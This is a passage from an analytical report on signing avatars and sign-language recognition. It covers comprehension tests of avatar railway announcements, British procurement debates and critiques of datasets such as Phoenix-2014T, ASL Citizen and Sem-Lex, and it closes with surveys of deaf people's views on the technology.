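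These averages combine ratings of the human and the avatars, so they don't show how much deaf and hearing people differed on either avatar. They may well understate the gap for Anna. People who had learned ASL early rated the human higher on comprehension and impression than others did, but rated Anna lower on all four measures, and such opposite differences can cancel out in an average. On attitude, impression and naturalness, the groups' ratings differed significantly for both the human and Anna, but not for the motion-capture avatar.

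Age of learning and hearing status are hard to separate here, because the deaf participants had started learning ASL at about six on average and the hearing participants at 17. Participants who learned later tended to rate Anna higher, with moderate correlations of 0.33 to 0.39. Early learners are probably quicker to notice unnatural movement. A public body that tests a scripted avatar on hearing staff who learned to sign as adults is likely to get overly favorable ratings.

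The three groups largely agreed on where avatars are suitable. On average, participants thought avatars could help on websites and in public places, but were significantly less keen on them as interpreters in face-to-face meetings. WFD and WASLI had made much the same distinction.

Ratings of single signs provide little information about grammar, and people can misjudge how much they have understood. In a small study in Kazakhstan, ten deaf signers preferred the facial expressions of an avatar built from video of human signing, but translated more precisely when they watched one that the research team had animated by hand (Imashev and Alizadeh, 2026, *The Iterative Development and Evaluation Framework for Kazakh-Russian Signing Avatars*). This result is a reason not to choose an avatar on looks alone.

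### How much of a train announcement gets through

Wasserroth and colleagues tested what people understood from a signing avatar. Nine expert users of German Sign Language wore a headset that made the avatar appear in the room with them. It signed six pre-recorded railway announcements, and the participants repeated in sign what they had understood. Professional interpreters translated these repetitions into German, and the researchers scored each unit of meaning, such as a time or a place.

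On average, participants understood less than half of the units. They did fairly well with times and most place names, but some took "13" for "3", an error that could make a passenger miss a train. Several leaned forward or squinted at the avatar, which they did not do when talking with the human interpreter. Letting people move and resize the avatar didn't improve comprehension, though the researchers had hoped it would, and participants found the adjustable version significantly more stressful.

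The avatar was not the only source of difficulty. Participants struggled with the headset's menu and missed the beginnings of some announcements. Some sentences included a train number, a city, a time and two platforms, which is a lot to remember from any signer, and the study had no human signer for comparison. In an earlier experiment that Quandt and colleagues describe, deaf young adults solved mathematics problems equally well whether a human or an avatar presented them, though they all preferred the human.

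The German test also cannot show whether deaf and hearing people understood different amounts. One participant was a hearing interpreter, and the researchers did not compare results by hearing status. They count seven deaf participants but also give the share as 88.9%, which would be eight out of nine. The avatar lacked mouthing and varied facial expressions, so the result does not apply directly to Signapse's photorealistic signers. But it suggests that even station announcements, which almost everyone considers a safe use, can fail if nobody tests them with signers.

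### Avatars on British railways

Britain has made extensive use of avatars in public services. According to Signapse, by the end of 2024 the Rail Delivery Group, which represents train companies, was adding signed translations to its disruption map videos on station screens, websites and social media. Signapse's *The Future of Accessible Travel* (2024) describes a phone service that South Western Railway launched in September 2024 to translate travel information into British Sign Language (BSL). The service won a rail industry award in 2026.

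Suppliers argue that deaf passengers miss spoken announcements and that human translators cannot keep up with timetable changes. Zero Project's *AI-driven photorealistic sign language translation for public communication* makes the case for Signapse by citing real-time information for 2,579 stations, a cost reduction of more than 70%, and delivery that is ten times faster. Deaf people make up 30% of the company's team.

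The savings are relative to motion capture, so a railway can't use them to work out how much it would save compared with paying a deaf translator to sign on film. The same page describes the system as "impacting 100 million passengers", but the British Deaf Association estimates that 87,000 people use BSL as their first language. Most of the people included in the larger figure don't sign, as with the market figures for gloves.

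In *Sign Language* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Simon Lightwood said that the Department for Transport and its public bodies had not yet directly taken steps to develop or use AI for BSL. But the department had supported Signapse's app through an innovation fund. The department's *British Sign Language 5-year plan* (2026) counts only 24 items that it produced in BSL in the year to 2026, up from six the year before. The fourfold increase shows that a department can get more BSL content when it orders more, although a supplier could also cite these figures to show how little people produce without AI.

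The British Deaf Association, which represents BSL signers, published a discussion paper on AI in April 2025. It said it was neither for nor against the technology in principle. It thought that having far more websites in BSL would be a tremendous step forward. It also said translation appeared to work well in narrow areas such as station displays, though it cited no test. Its conditions were high quality, leading professional roles for deaf people, and a safety framework.

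The association also criticised the focus on translating English into BSL, calling it a political choice based on the assumption that what deaf people need is access to messages from the English-speaking majority. Leahy's complaint about gloves was nearly the opposite, that they did nothing to help deaf people understand speech. A deaf passenger needs translation in both directions, because someone who learns from a screen that the last train is cancelled still has to ask staff how to get home. The Hartree Centre (2025), a British public research centre, pointed out that existing avatars do not let deaf passengers reply in sign.

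Another train company, Southeastern, uses a video service that connects passengers with trained human interpreters for help with tickets and live journey questions, according to Railway Supply's *World Hearing Day train operator accessibility*. Passengers can hold a conversation through this service, which they cannot do with an announcement on a screen, so a railway could reasonably provide both.

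Outside Britain, Signapse has served three American airports with ASL avatars, according to Zero Project. In Australia, researchers at QUT, a university in Brisbane, asked deaf travellers about an avatar for trains and platforms. The travellers said they would ideally want live interpreters, but they still found the avatar appealing, partly because it could translate announcements immediately as long as it already had signs for the words.

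### Translation and live interpreting

*BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) gives the most detailed argument about what British public bodies should buy. Researchers at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and Newcastle University wrote the report, and the chair of the British Deaf Association and the president of the World Federation of the Deaf wrote its foreword.

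Hickman and colleagues separate translation from interpreting. Translation covers material that somebody can review and correct before release, such as a hospital leaflet or a planned announcement, while interpreting happens during a live exchange. If an avatar translating a leaflet signs that a medicine should be taken before meals instead of after, a deaf translator can catch the mistake while the leaflet is still a draft. When the same mistake happens during a consultation, the patient may have gone home with the wrong instructions before anyone notices.

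A human interpreter can also ask a speaker to clarify. The British Deaf Association quotes a deaf participant in its discussions who asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" Another participant, however, suggested that AI might protect confidentiality in new ways. Some patients might prefer an AI interpreter for a psychological assessment, especially in a small deaf community where they could know the human interpreter socially.

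How much a mistake matters depends on more than the setting. Hickman and colleagues point out that ordering food in a café can be life-threatening for someone with a severe allergy. The association writes that recording in advance allows quality checks "at least in theory", but the translation is safer only if someone does them. An avatar's speed is most useful when nobody has to inspect each video, so the supplier and the buyer both have a reason to skip the checks.

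Suppliers are now moving towards live use. In March 2026, Signapse announced a "live-capable" photorealistic signer for German Sign Language with a German streaming company and planned to launch it in September (*Real-Time Accessibility*, 2026). The British Deaf Association had expected live translation from speech into signing to arrive before two-way conversation. Live streams could include news, which WFD and WASLI named as a concern.

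### Five harms and eight recommendations

Hickman and colleagues expect five harms if public bodies buy signing avatars without deaf expertise:

- Avatars may sign inaccurately, partly because many systems learn from interpreters, whose signing is more deliberate than everyday signing.
- Simplified output may erode BSL itself, as hearing people mistake it for the real language and regional signs drop out.
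- Deaf children may learn language from a poor model if avatars are their first exposure to signing.
- Avatars may displace interpreters and translators.
- Deaf people may lose trust in public services and stop using them.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Tests such as the German one support the concern about accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the harm to children would arise only if nurseries or schools used avatars in place of fluent signers. They do not describe any patient injured by a British avatar or any interpreter who lost a job to one. But they are writing about what to do before signing a contract, and a hospital should check translations before anyone is injured.

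Three of the eight recommendations are for the staff who buy the systems. They should set standards specific to BSL that involve deaf linguists and require suppliers to disclose their training data. They should carry out an impact assessment led by deaf people, starting with whether the service needs AI at all. When comparing bids, they should count benefits to the signing community as well as technical performance.

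Three more recommendations are for government, which should update its purchasing guidance, fund a national network of BSL experts, and give permanent deaf advisory groups decision-making authority over digital services that affect signers. The last two, on accountability, call for an independent oversight body with a deaf majority and annual public reports, in BSL, from every public body that uses the technology.

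This is a demanding programme for a small language community, and the researchers are inconsistent about its cost. They conclude that public bodies can follow the recommendations within existing budgets, but also ask for sustained core funding for the expert network. Without that funding, the same few deaf experts would probably have to review every purchase.

The researchers are also unclear about how much power deaf people should have. They want deaf representatives to have "genuine authority to halt or redirect" a purchase, but their procedure only lets representatives recommend against AI and asks officials to explain themselves if they reject the recommendation. This is much weaker than a veto, because an official who has promised savings to a minister could give an explanation and go ahead with the purchase.

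### The interpreter shortage

Suppliers can point to a real shortage of interpreters. Sophie Kang (2025), in *The BDA is right to signal caution on AI and BSL*, writes that there are not enough qualified interpreters for every interaction with a deaf person. Kang works for an interpreting company, so she has little obvious reason to promote a competitor, and she supports AI only if signers have a say in its development. Wasserroth and colleagues cite about 850 interpreters for some 80,000 people in Germany, or one for every 94.

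Hickman and colleagues accept that there are interpreter shortages, particularly in rural areas and specialist fields, but dispute that they justify automation. Interpreters also report too little work and badly organised bookings, and the researchers blame low public-sector rates for driving qualified people away. They fear that a hospital that can't find interpreters will buy an avatar, order fewer hours from the interpreters it has, and lose some of them. When the avatar failed in a complicated case, fewer interpreters would be available, and that shortage would be used to justify buying more AI.

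The circle is plausible, but so far only a prediction. Much depends on what an avatar replaces. Not every station had an interpreter on the platform before avatars arrived, so a signed delay notice adds access without taking a booking from an interpreter. In recorded translation, where avatars work best, the jobs at risk include those of deaf translators. The British Deaf Association worries that AI could devalue their skills even as the total amount of translated material grows. A technology sold as help for deaf people could therefore put some of them out of work before it affects hearing interpreters.

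Rebecca Mansell, the association's chief executive, asked MPs in September 2025 for round-the-clock access to interpreters instead, like that in Scotland. Her evidence, published as the Women and Equalities Committee's *Access to British Sign Language* (2025), describes a video service that connected deaf patients in England and Wales with human interpreters during the pandemic. She described it as having "an interpreter in your pocket". The service ended, and she now has to wait two weeks for an interpreter even when she needs an urgent appointment.

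Signapse's *Bringing Sign Language AI to Mobile Phones* (2024) had used almost the same phrase, an "interpreter in their pocket", for a service that translates travel announcements. A travel app would not have helped Mansell in hospital with her son, where she needed someone to interpret both ways.

Some deaf leaders are more enthusiastic about the technology. Craig Crowley, chief executive of the charity Action Deafness, whose home page Signapse translated, wrote that embracing AI thoughtfully and inclusively could improve communication, learning and quality of life for deaf people. As co-chair of the government's BSL advisory board, Crowley also gave evidence to MPs alongside Mansell, so deaf leaders who support AI and those who support more human interpreting are not opposing camps.

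### Consultation after the decision

In *BSL Is Not for Sale*, Hickman and colleagues direct much of their anger at the way suppliers and public bodies often bring in deaf people only to test finished systems. A tester can report that a sign is wrong or a face is stiff, but by then somebody else has decided that the service needs an avatar, what it should say and what data it should learn from.

Hickman and colleagues describe a recent demonstration in which a company showed ministers and major deaf organisations signing that did not meet basic standards of communication. Such a system can look fine to officials who don't sign. In another case, a developer asked deaf evaluators to judge an avatar's appearance separately from whether they understood its signs. The question made little sense because an avatar's face and body are part of what it signs. Deaf researchers could have pointed this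 out before anyone designed the test. For this example, they cite De Meulder (2021), *Is "good enough" good enough?*, which urges developers to examine their assumptions about deaf people as well as their data and their use of feedback.

Even good feedback may change little. In 2011, Kipp and colleagues' participants named facial expression and mouthing among their priorities. Fourteen years later, Wasserroth and colleagues tested controls for adjusting an avatar that had no mouthing and an unchanging face. They warned participants about such limitations beforehand, but participants still complained about them, so signers again spent time explaining a problem the field already knew about. The researchers recommended involving deaf communities in future development.

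Employing deaf people is better than inviting them to a final test, and Signapse's 30% is a substantial share. But Hickman and colleagues warn that staff or advisory-board members cannot by themselves stand in for the community. An employee may greatly improve an avatar without having a say in whether a hospital should use it. The researchers are not fully independent either, since the British Deaf Association and the team at Signly, which makes technology to support human translators, reviewed drafts of their report.

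A broader consultation is now under way. RNID's *AI and British Sign Language* (2025) announced a "first of its kind" project with partners from across the deaf sector. RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) reported its start in March 2026, led by seven charities under a government-backed programme for public dialogue. In September, RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026) invited signers to discuss where AI might help and how it might affect their language. The consultation comes late for the railways, which had signed disruption maps in stations by the end of 2024, but is better timed for live interpreting, which British public services have not yet handed over to avatars.

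## Sign-language datasets built around what was convenient for researchers

A sign-language program learns from a dataset of labelled videos, and the choice of signers, signs and labels limits what it can later recognise. In 2024 Desai and colleagues, five deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers, reviewed how the field makes these choices. They concluded that the field's mostly hearing researchers tended to do what was convenient or what they thought was important.

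### How the review worked

Desai and colleagues searched an online archive where computer scientists post their papers and found 222 from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language". They kept papers about software that takes in signing and excluded reviews, theses and work on avatars. Two of the researchers judged each abstract and a third settled disagreements, which left 137 papers. They then removed 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had never been formally published, but kept unpublished ones from 2023, which might still have been under review. They removed ten more that did not fit, leaving 101.

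Two people read each paper and recorded its stated motivation, its datasets and labels, and any earlier models it built on. A third person settled disagreements. Deciding on a paper's main motivation takes more judgement than counting its datasets. Half of the papers date from 2023, so the review describes the field as it was three years ago.

### Why researchers say they do this work

In 64 of the 101 papers, the main motivation was to remove communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Desai and colleagues agree that such barriers exist, but found most of the papers' descriptions of them oversimplified or wrong. For example, Hu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the barrier may leave deaf people lonely or mentally ill.

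The reviewers also objected that so much of the field pursued this one goal. Few researchers studied sign languages for their own sake, for example by building software that labels handshapes and movements for linguists.

Some deaf people do want translation. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, asked ten deaf and hard-of-hearing ASL signers which problems researchers should work on. Nine chose real-time translation from signing into speech or text. Only one chose software for understanding ASL's grammar and vocabulary, which was the most popular choice among the machine-learning practitioners in the same study. Ten people, all with university degrees, cannot represent American signers. But their answers suggest that the reviewers object more to bad descriptions of deaf people than to translation as a goal.

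Tang and Piper cite the same study as evidence that misconceptions persist among machine-learning experts. It surveyed 35 of them, 19 of whom had worked on sign languages, and included true-or-false questions about deaf people and ASL:

- About a quarter thought that ASL was a universal language.
- Nearly a quarter thought that it was a visual form of spoken English.
- Sixty per cent did not know that most deaf people who sign are bilingual.

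People who had worked on sign languages did not score significantly better, but the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up. Kamikubo and colleagues also paired machine-learning experts with deaf ASL experts to plan imaginary projects. One machine-learning expert asked how varied the data should be, and whether "TV interpreters with the same outfit and backgrounds would suffice".

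Some specialists still describe translation as a remedy for deafness. Nunnari, Luna Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *9th Workshop on Sign Language Translation and Avatar Technologies (SLTAT 2025)*, write that automatic translation would provide a "low-cost, non-invasive alternative to cochlear implants". A cochlear implant is a surgically fitted device that gives a deaf person some access to sound. Translation software does not do this, and many implant users also sign, so the comparison makes sense only if both are seen as ways of fixing the deaf person.

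It is a single phrase in the organisers' introduction and does not show what views the workshop's 30 papers express. The organisers also call human interpreters the gold standard for services such as health care, and admit an "unfair imbalance" between the many technologists in the field and the few linguists and deaf representatives.

### How weather forecasts became the standard test

Desai and colleagues identified 43 public datasets in the papers. The breakdown covers 42 of them: 16 used only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers, 11 used a mixture, three used only interpreters, and 12 did not specify who the signers were. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether a program has learned from deaf adults or from hearing students in their second year of ASL.

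Of the 60 papers on continuous signing, meaning whole sentences instead of single signs, 41 used at least one of the three interpreter-only datasets. All three came from television, including German weather forecasts and BBC programmes.

The weather forecasts solved several problems for researchers. Earlier collections of continuous signing were small, according to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues. Phoenix-2014T, the forecast dataset released in 2018, had about 8,000 short sequences with both glosses and German sentences. Broadcasters had already paid for the interpreting, the studio looked the same every day, and forecasts use a limited vocabulary. The paper that introduced the dataset also described how to train one neural network to translate video into text. Later researchers could show progress by beating the previous score on the same forecasts.

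Scarcity alone does not explain the choice. Linguists had been recording deaf people's conversations for years, and some of their collections are larger than Phoenix-2014T. The figures below come from Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues:

| Dataset | Source of the signing | Signers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-2014T | Interpreted German weather forecasts | 9 | 11 |
| BOBSL | Interpreted BBC programmes | 39 | 1,467 |
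| BSL Corpus | Recordings made for linguistic research | 249 | 125 |
| DGS Corpus (German Sign Language) | Recordings made for linguistic research | 330 | 50 |

Conversation among hundreds of signers is much harder for a program to translate than weather forecasts signed by nine interpreters, and linguists did not annotate their recordings for machine translation. A researcher who wanted a publishable result had good reason to choose the forecasts, even though they reveal less about how deaf people sign.

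### Interpreters as the standard of quality

Television interpreters sign a German weather forecast while the forecaster is still talking. Under that pressure, they may leave things out or stay close to the German wording. A program trained on these broadcasts learns to turn signing back into the German sentence it was translated from, but a deaf person describing a pain to a doctor isn't translating from German. Most interpreters are also hearing, and researchers have documented deaf viewers struggling to understand the interpreters in some of the broadcasts used for training. Deaf users may therefore have to sign more like television interpreters to make the software work.

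Interpreters also serve as the standard for judging finished systems, even though deaf people often question the quality of human interpreting, as Tang and Piper point out. *Cripping AI* (2026) asks whom sign-language technologies primarily serve if interpreters are the benchmark. Software that worked as well as a qualified interpreter would be a great improvement for a patient who otherwise had none, so interpreters are a sensible standard for a service, though a poor sample of how deaf people sign.

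A high score on the weather forecasts doesn't even show that a system translates them correctly. The usual measure, BLEU, counts how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "tomorrow it will rain in the north". The output "tomorrow it will rain in the south" gets the location wrong, but BLEU would score it above the correct "Northern areas can expect rain tomorrow" because it shares six words with the reference instead of two.

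Even a perfect score would show only that a program understands a few professional interpreters signing about the weather in a studio. Programs often fit too closely to the appearance and style of the people they were trained on, so success with these interpreters is weak evidence that a program would understand anyone else.

### How a fixed list removes people's own signs

Two newer datasets of single ASL signs, from 2023, feature deaf and hard-of-hearing signers who were asked for their consent and paid. The collection procedures still filter out some of what these people would normally sign.

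*ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023) asked people to contribute to a shared dictionary. A website showed each contributor a video of a trained ASL signer making a sign. The contributor then recorded their own version, which the website filed under the same label, so nobody had to work out afterwards which sign it showed. Fifty-two people, including the trained signer, produced 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs.

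Suppose a contributor's family has its own sign for "birthday". She watches the demonstration and copies the sign it shows. The dataset records her face, her living room and the speed of her signing, but not the sign she uses at home, unless the dictionary already lists it as a separate entry. A program trained on the dataset can learn that people make the same sign slightly differently, but not that they use different signs for the same thing.

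Kezar, Pontecorvo and colleagues (2023), in *The Sem-Lex Benchmark*, gave people more freedom. Each of their 41 signers watched a sign such as CAT and responded with the first three related signs that came to mind, perhaps DOG, MOUSE and MILK. This also ensured that people knew the signs they recorded. The filtering came later, when labellers processed the videos:

1. The labeller typed possible English translations and searched two databases of ASL signs, ASL-LEX and SignBank.
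2. If a sign in the results matched, the labeller selected it. Small differences were acceptable, such as DUCK with two fingers instead of four, but a sign that differed in more than one of handshape, movement and location was probably not a match.
3. If neither database contained the sign, the labeller described it in writing.
4. If the labeller was unsure, the researchers excluded the video. They removed 2,288 videos for this reason.

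Kezar and colleagues kept 18,393 videos of signs that were not on Sem-Lex's predefined list, more than a fifth of the total, with written descriptions. Other researchers can use these videos, so Desai and colleagues are not quite right that Sem-Lex discards such signs. But Kezar and colleagues trained and tested their own programs only on signs that matched ASL-LEX. They also left out of the training and test sets any sign with fewer than five videos, which excluded 945 of the 3,149 labelled signs. For a program trained on what remained, the effect was much the same as discarding the other videos.

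The lost signs are unlikely to be spread evenly across signers. Desai and colleagues cite Joseph Hill on the historical bias of ASL dictionaries towards white people's signing. If a Black contributor answers with a sign from her own community that neither database lists, the labeller writes a description and the program never learns the sign. She still counts as a contributor, so the dataset looks more diverse than the signing a program learns from it. The reviewers infer this from the procedure and do not measure how many Black signers' variants it removed. Only three of the 41 signers were Black.

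Kezar and colleagues did try to detect racial and gender bias. They reserved the videos of ten people for testing, a group with a higher share of women and non-white signers than the whole dataset. This test can show whether a program recognises a Black woman making a dictionary sign, but not whether it recognises signs she uses that the dictionary lacks. Asking people to choose between two chatbot answers has a similar limit, because neither may be the answer they would have given.

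Programs trained on copied signs also do worse on freely chosen ones. Yin, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models*, trained two programs on ASL Citizen, in which dozens of deaf signers copied signs. They then tested the programs on pairs such as KING and QUEEN, which differ only in handshape. A program succeeded on a pair if it reliably separated the two signs and did so better than an untrained copy of itself. On ASL Citizen videos, the better program succeeded with 81% of pairs and the other with 70%. On Sem-Lex, where other deaf signers chose their own signs, these figures fell to 49% and 45%. Filming conditions also differed, and the Sem-Lex test used 71 pairs instead of 259, so copying may explain only part of the drop.

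### Labels borrowed from English

Half of the reviewed papers, 51, used glosses, either as the program's output or as a step towards a translation. Glosses are convenient because they divide a hard problem in two. One program turns the video into a row of capitalised words, and another turns that row into a sentence, using existing methods for translating between written languages. But the second program receives only the words, not the video. If the first program reduces a vehicle spiralling downwards to CAR DOWN, the second has no information about the spiral.

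Linguists design gloss systems for particular research questions, and the systems differ a great deal, but Desai and colleagues found that almost none of the papers described the one they used. WLASL, a popular dataset of single signs collected from websites, gives the label PRESENT to two different signs, one meaning a gift and the other the current time. It also gives a single ASL sign two labels, DORM and DORMITORY, so a program that recognises the sign correctly can still be marked wrong for choosing the other label.

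Such errors can make a new method look better than it is. In 2023, Zuo and colleagues, relying mainly on datasets like WLASL, reported that similarities in meaning between English glosses could help a program recognise signs, since signs with related meanings sometimes look alike. Desai and colleagues point out that the method may have raised scores partly by linking duplicate labels such as DORM and DORMITORY. That part of the improvement would not be evidence about sign languages.

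### Models trained on other things

Most sign-language datasets are too small to train a good model from scratch, so researchers often start with one trained on other material. In 34 of the papers, software first reduced the signer to a moving stick figure. This software was trained on videos of actions and gestures, in which handshapes are much less detailed than in signing. Some researchers then removed the stick figure's facial points, even when working with whole sentences, where the face carries grammar.

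Of the 59 papers whose programs worked directly from video or images, 42 used models that others had trained, and 24 of these used only models trained on material without signing, such as photographs of objects or clips of people playing sports. Desai, Berger and colleagues found that a model trained only on action clips identified the correct sign 0.4% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on ASL Citizen. This doesn't show that starting with action clips harms a program that later learns from signing, but the reviewers complained that none of the 101 papers had measured whether the borrowed model improved recognition of some signs at the expense of others.

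Yin and colleagues later found a similar trade-off between stick figures and ordinary video. The stick-figure program separated 86% of the pairs that differed in handshape, compared with 69% for the video program, but 68% of the pairs that differed in location, compared with 81%. The loss of handshapes that Desai and colleagues feared was therefore not its main weakness. It did worse on location probably because stick-figure methods often adjust for the signer's position, which can blur the difference between a sign at the forehead and one at the chin.

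### The case for convenient data

Researchers can reasonably defend using convenient data because sign-language data is scarce. In Kamikubo and colleagues' survey, 11 of the 19 practitioners with sign-language experience named a lack of data and annotation as a major difficulty. Programs that translate between written languages can learn from tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, while Phoenix-2014T has about 8,000. Labelling more signing requires people who know both the signed and the written language well, and it is often unclear where one sign ends and the next begins. Without interpreted broadcasts, a researcher might have had too little data to train anything.

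Clean labels matter too. Desai, Berger and colleagues compared a program trained on ASL Citizen with one trained on WLASL, using 1,075 signs that both datasets contained. The first identified 74% correctly and the second 8%. The first program had an advantage because the test videos came from ASL Citizen, and it had also learned from more videos. But the size of the gap suggests that careful collection also made a difference.

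Copying a model signer also makes more sense for a dictionary than for translation. ASL Citizen is meant for people who see a sign and repeat it to a webcam to learn what it means. Its program ranked the correct sign first 63% of the time and in the top ten 91% of the time, though the first-place rate ranged from 43% to 75% depending on the signer. The researchers warned against using the dataset alone for translation, because single signs leave out most of the grammar. They also acknowledged that the program cannot handle signs outside its vocabulary, so someone who looks up a sign used only in her own community will get nothing but wrong answers.

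Deaf researchers took part in every stage of ASL Citizen, and two of its creators were among the five people who later criticised it. Their involvement led to consent forms in ASL, payment for participants, and an intended use for the dataset that signers might want. But there was still a conflict between letting people sign as they liked and knowing exactly what each video showed. Desai and colleagues want deaf researchers to make such trade-offs because deaf researchers have more at stake, but do not claim that those researchers will always make the right choice.

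Other researchers stated the limits of their data. Kezar and colleagues reported that their signers were not representative in race, ethnicity or gender. The BOBSL paper discussed at length how interpreted signing differs from ordinary signing, but most of the papers that used these interpreted datasets did not.

### What newer datasets and methods fix

Many recent programs translate directly from video to text without glosses. This removes the step that turned the spiralling vehicle into CAR DOWN and lets researchers use unglossed videos. The programs usually learn from subtitles instead, which follow the spoken language and may leave out or reorder what the signer expresses, especially when the signer is interpreting live. Most leading programs also still do not treat eyebrows, head tilt or posture as a separate source of information, according to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, so a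 program that skips glosses may still miss a question marked only on the face.

Datasets have grown, but many of the largest still come from interpreted broadcasts. Web videos offer more variety. YouTube-ASL has 984 hours of signing from more than 2,500 people, far more signers than any television dataset. But collecting videos this way brings back the consent problem that ASL Citizen avoided by recruiting contributors. People who post a video for friends or followers have not necessarily agreed to its use in training a translation program.

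A bigger dataset can also be less representative of how deaf people sign. PopSign has about 175,000 smartphone videos, more than ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex combined, but they show only 250 signs, and the 47 people who made them were learning ASL, according to *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (2026). Kezar and colleagues suggest that training data should match the people who will use the product. By that rule, PopSign may suit software for learners, but it would be a poor basis for a service that deaf patients use to talk to a doctor.

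Another approach is to get more out of existing data. Kezar, Munikote and colleagues, in *The American Sign Language Knowledge Graph*, combined 11 sources of information about the form and meaning of ASL signs to help programs learn without huge numbers of labelled videos. This uses the linguistic knowledge that Desai and colleagues found missing from much of the field, although programs can inherit gaps from dictionaries as easily as from videos.

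*Cripping AI* recommends testing systems in situations from deaf people's lives, such as watching the news or attending a lecture. A viewer could then say whether she understood the news, which researchers can't learn by counting matching words.

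## What deaf people say when they are asked

Most of the objections to gloves, avatars and datasets come from scholars, teachers and organisations, who may not speak for signers in general. Since 2023, researchers and advocates have gathered a wider range of views through two surveys, one of American signers and one open to people in any country, and an analysis of three public webinars. Most survey respondents saw some use for the technology, and most worried about who would make it and who would profit. Neither survey was large or representative, and the wording of the questions affected some of the results.

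### Where American signers would use automatic translation

*U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Tran, Ladner and Bragg, 2023) reports a survey of 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about future software for translating between ASL and English. The researchers recruited participants through email lists and social media, and presented every question in both ASL video and written English. To show they knew ASL, participants had to read fingerspelled characters and identify three signs.

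Participants said medical settings were where they most often wanted an interpreter and could not get one, followed by professional and educational settings. But they were most willing to use software when going into a business, then at self-service kiosks and for informal learning. They were least willing to use it for mental health care, education and formal personal events.

The group was split over medical settings. On a scale from 1 to 5, most people chose either 1 or 5, so an average would describe almost nobody's view. The standard deviation was 1.75, close to the maximum of about 2 that would result if half the group had chosen 1 and half 5.

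Participants considered accuracy about as important for software as for human interpreters. They rated its importance at 4.9 for software and 5.0 for interpreters in medical settings, and at 3.6 for both at kiosks. But they were asked about their willingness without being told how well the software would work or what the alternative would be. Two patients with the same opinion of the technology could have answered 5 and 1 if the first compared it with having no interpreter and the second with having a good one.

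Tran and colleagues also gave participants a list of 41 possible concerns and 13 possible benefits. Of the 32 participants, 29 were concerned about hearing people profiting from ASL, and 28 were concerned that the software might weaken their legal right to other accommodations, such as interpreters. Twenty-nine saw a benefit in having services in more places or at the last minute. At least 26 people must therefore have chosen both the concern about profit and the benefit of availability, so most participants were both suspicious of the industry and interested in its product.

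Participants were choosier about devices. Twenty-nine would be comfortable with a phone app, but only six with signing gloves.

The researchers report that people who already knew about automatic translation had fewer concerns, and suggest that education might reduce concern. But the averages they print are 32.67 concerns for people who knew about it and 26.64 for everyone else, so either the statement or the figures must be wrong. If the figures are right, people who knew about the technology had more concerns, and a company could not dismiss its critics as uninformed.

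### Yes, no and "other"

In *"Nothing about us without us"*, Atwell, Imai and colleagues (2025) tried to reach deaf people outside the United States as well. Their survey received 42 responses between June 2024 and May 2025, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and nine hearing people. One respondent feared that hearing people would think there was an app for that, a comment Northeastern University used in its announcement.

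Seventeen of the deaf respondents (81%) were concerned about hearing people making money from the technology, compared with three of the nine hearing respondents (33%). The gap is large, but two more concerned hearing respondents would have raised the hearing share from 33% to 56%. Four of the nine hearing respondents were sign-language researchers, who may not see their own field as one where hearing people make money. Fifteen deaf respondents (71%) were also concerned that few deaf people lead or contribute to the work.

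The researchers then asked whether sign-language technologies should be developed:

| | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf (21) | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing (12) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing (9) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents said no. Eleven chose "other", which let them explain their answer, and no hearing respondent chose it. One deaf researcher was undecided but wrote that "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes". Another respondent thought the technology was coming anyway and that it was undecided who would lead it.

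Some people set conditions on what the technology is for, as well as on how it is made. One did not want to rely on anything non-human for interpreting, which sounded to them like "making it easier and cheaper for hearing people", but would probably support other technologies if deaf people led them. Two respondents said the technology should add to human interpreting, not replace it.

Respondents' access to interpreters seems to have influenced their answers. Nine described shortages or other barriers to getting an interpreter, and some of them thought technology could have helped. One said it offered independence when no interpreter was available. Others feared losing the interpreters they had. Atwell and colleagues suggest that region matters too, but they do not compare support for development between regions, and the sample is too small for a reliable comparison. When the researchers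 divided each deaf respondent's answer among the continents where they had lived, North America accounted for about half of the total. Nobody had lived in South America, although the researchers tried to recruit there.

### What came out of the #DeafSafeAI webinars

In autumn 2023, a group of interpreters' organisations, deaf advocates and academics held three webinars called "Are Deaf Communities READY for AI?" The webinars led to *Deaf-Safe AI* (2024), usually known by its hashtag, #DeafSafeAI, by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting. The Advisory Group later became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET).

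*What do you know about AIxAI?* (Kent, 2024) describes this work as a qualitative analysis of the webinars. That is more accurate than the description in a press release, *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* (2024), which calls it a survey of people who use ASL interpreting. The group sorted what people had said into themes, so there are no percentages to compare with the two surveys. Star Grieser, who heads the American interpreters' registry, explained in 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024) that the group had also wanted to run a survey in ASL, but "time did not permit".

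Slides by Killian, Grieser and colleagues (2024), in *#DeafSafeAI*, list three themes:

- **Results and outcomes:** who decides whether to use the technology, both individually and as a community.
- **Technological quality:** the data and models, safety and security, and informed consent.
- **Readiness:** whether the software works, whether deaf communities are prepared for it, and who is accountable when it fails.

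Jeff Shaul, a deaf member of the group, gave an example of the data problem in *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board* (2024), a talk to a Colorado advisory board. In Maine, people sign "Portland" in a way that signers elsewhere understand as "purple". A program that learned only the more common meaning would mistranslate a Maine signer asking for a bus to Portland.

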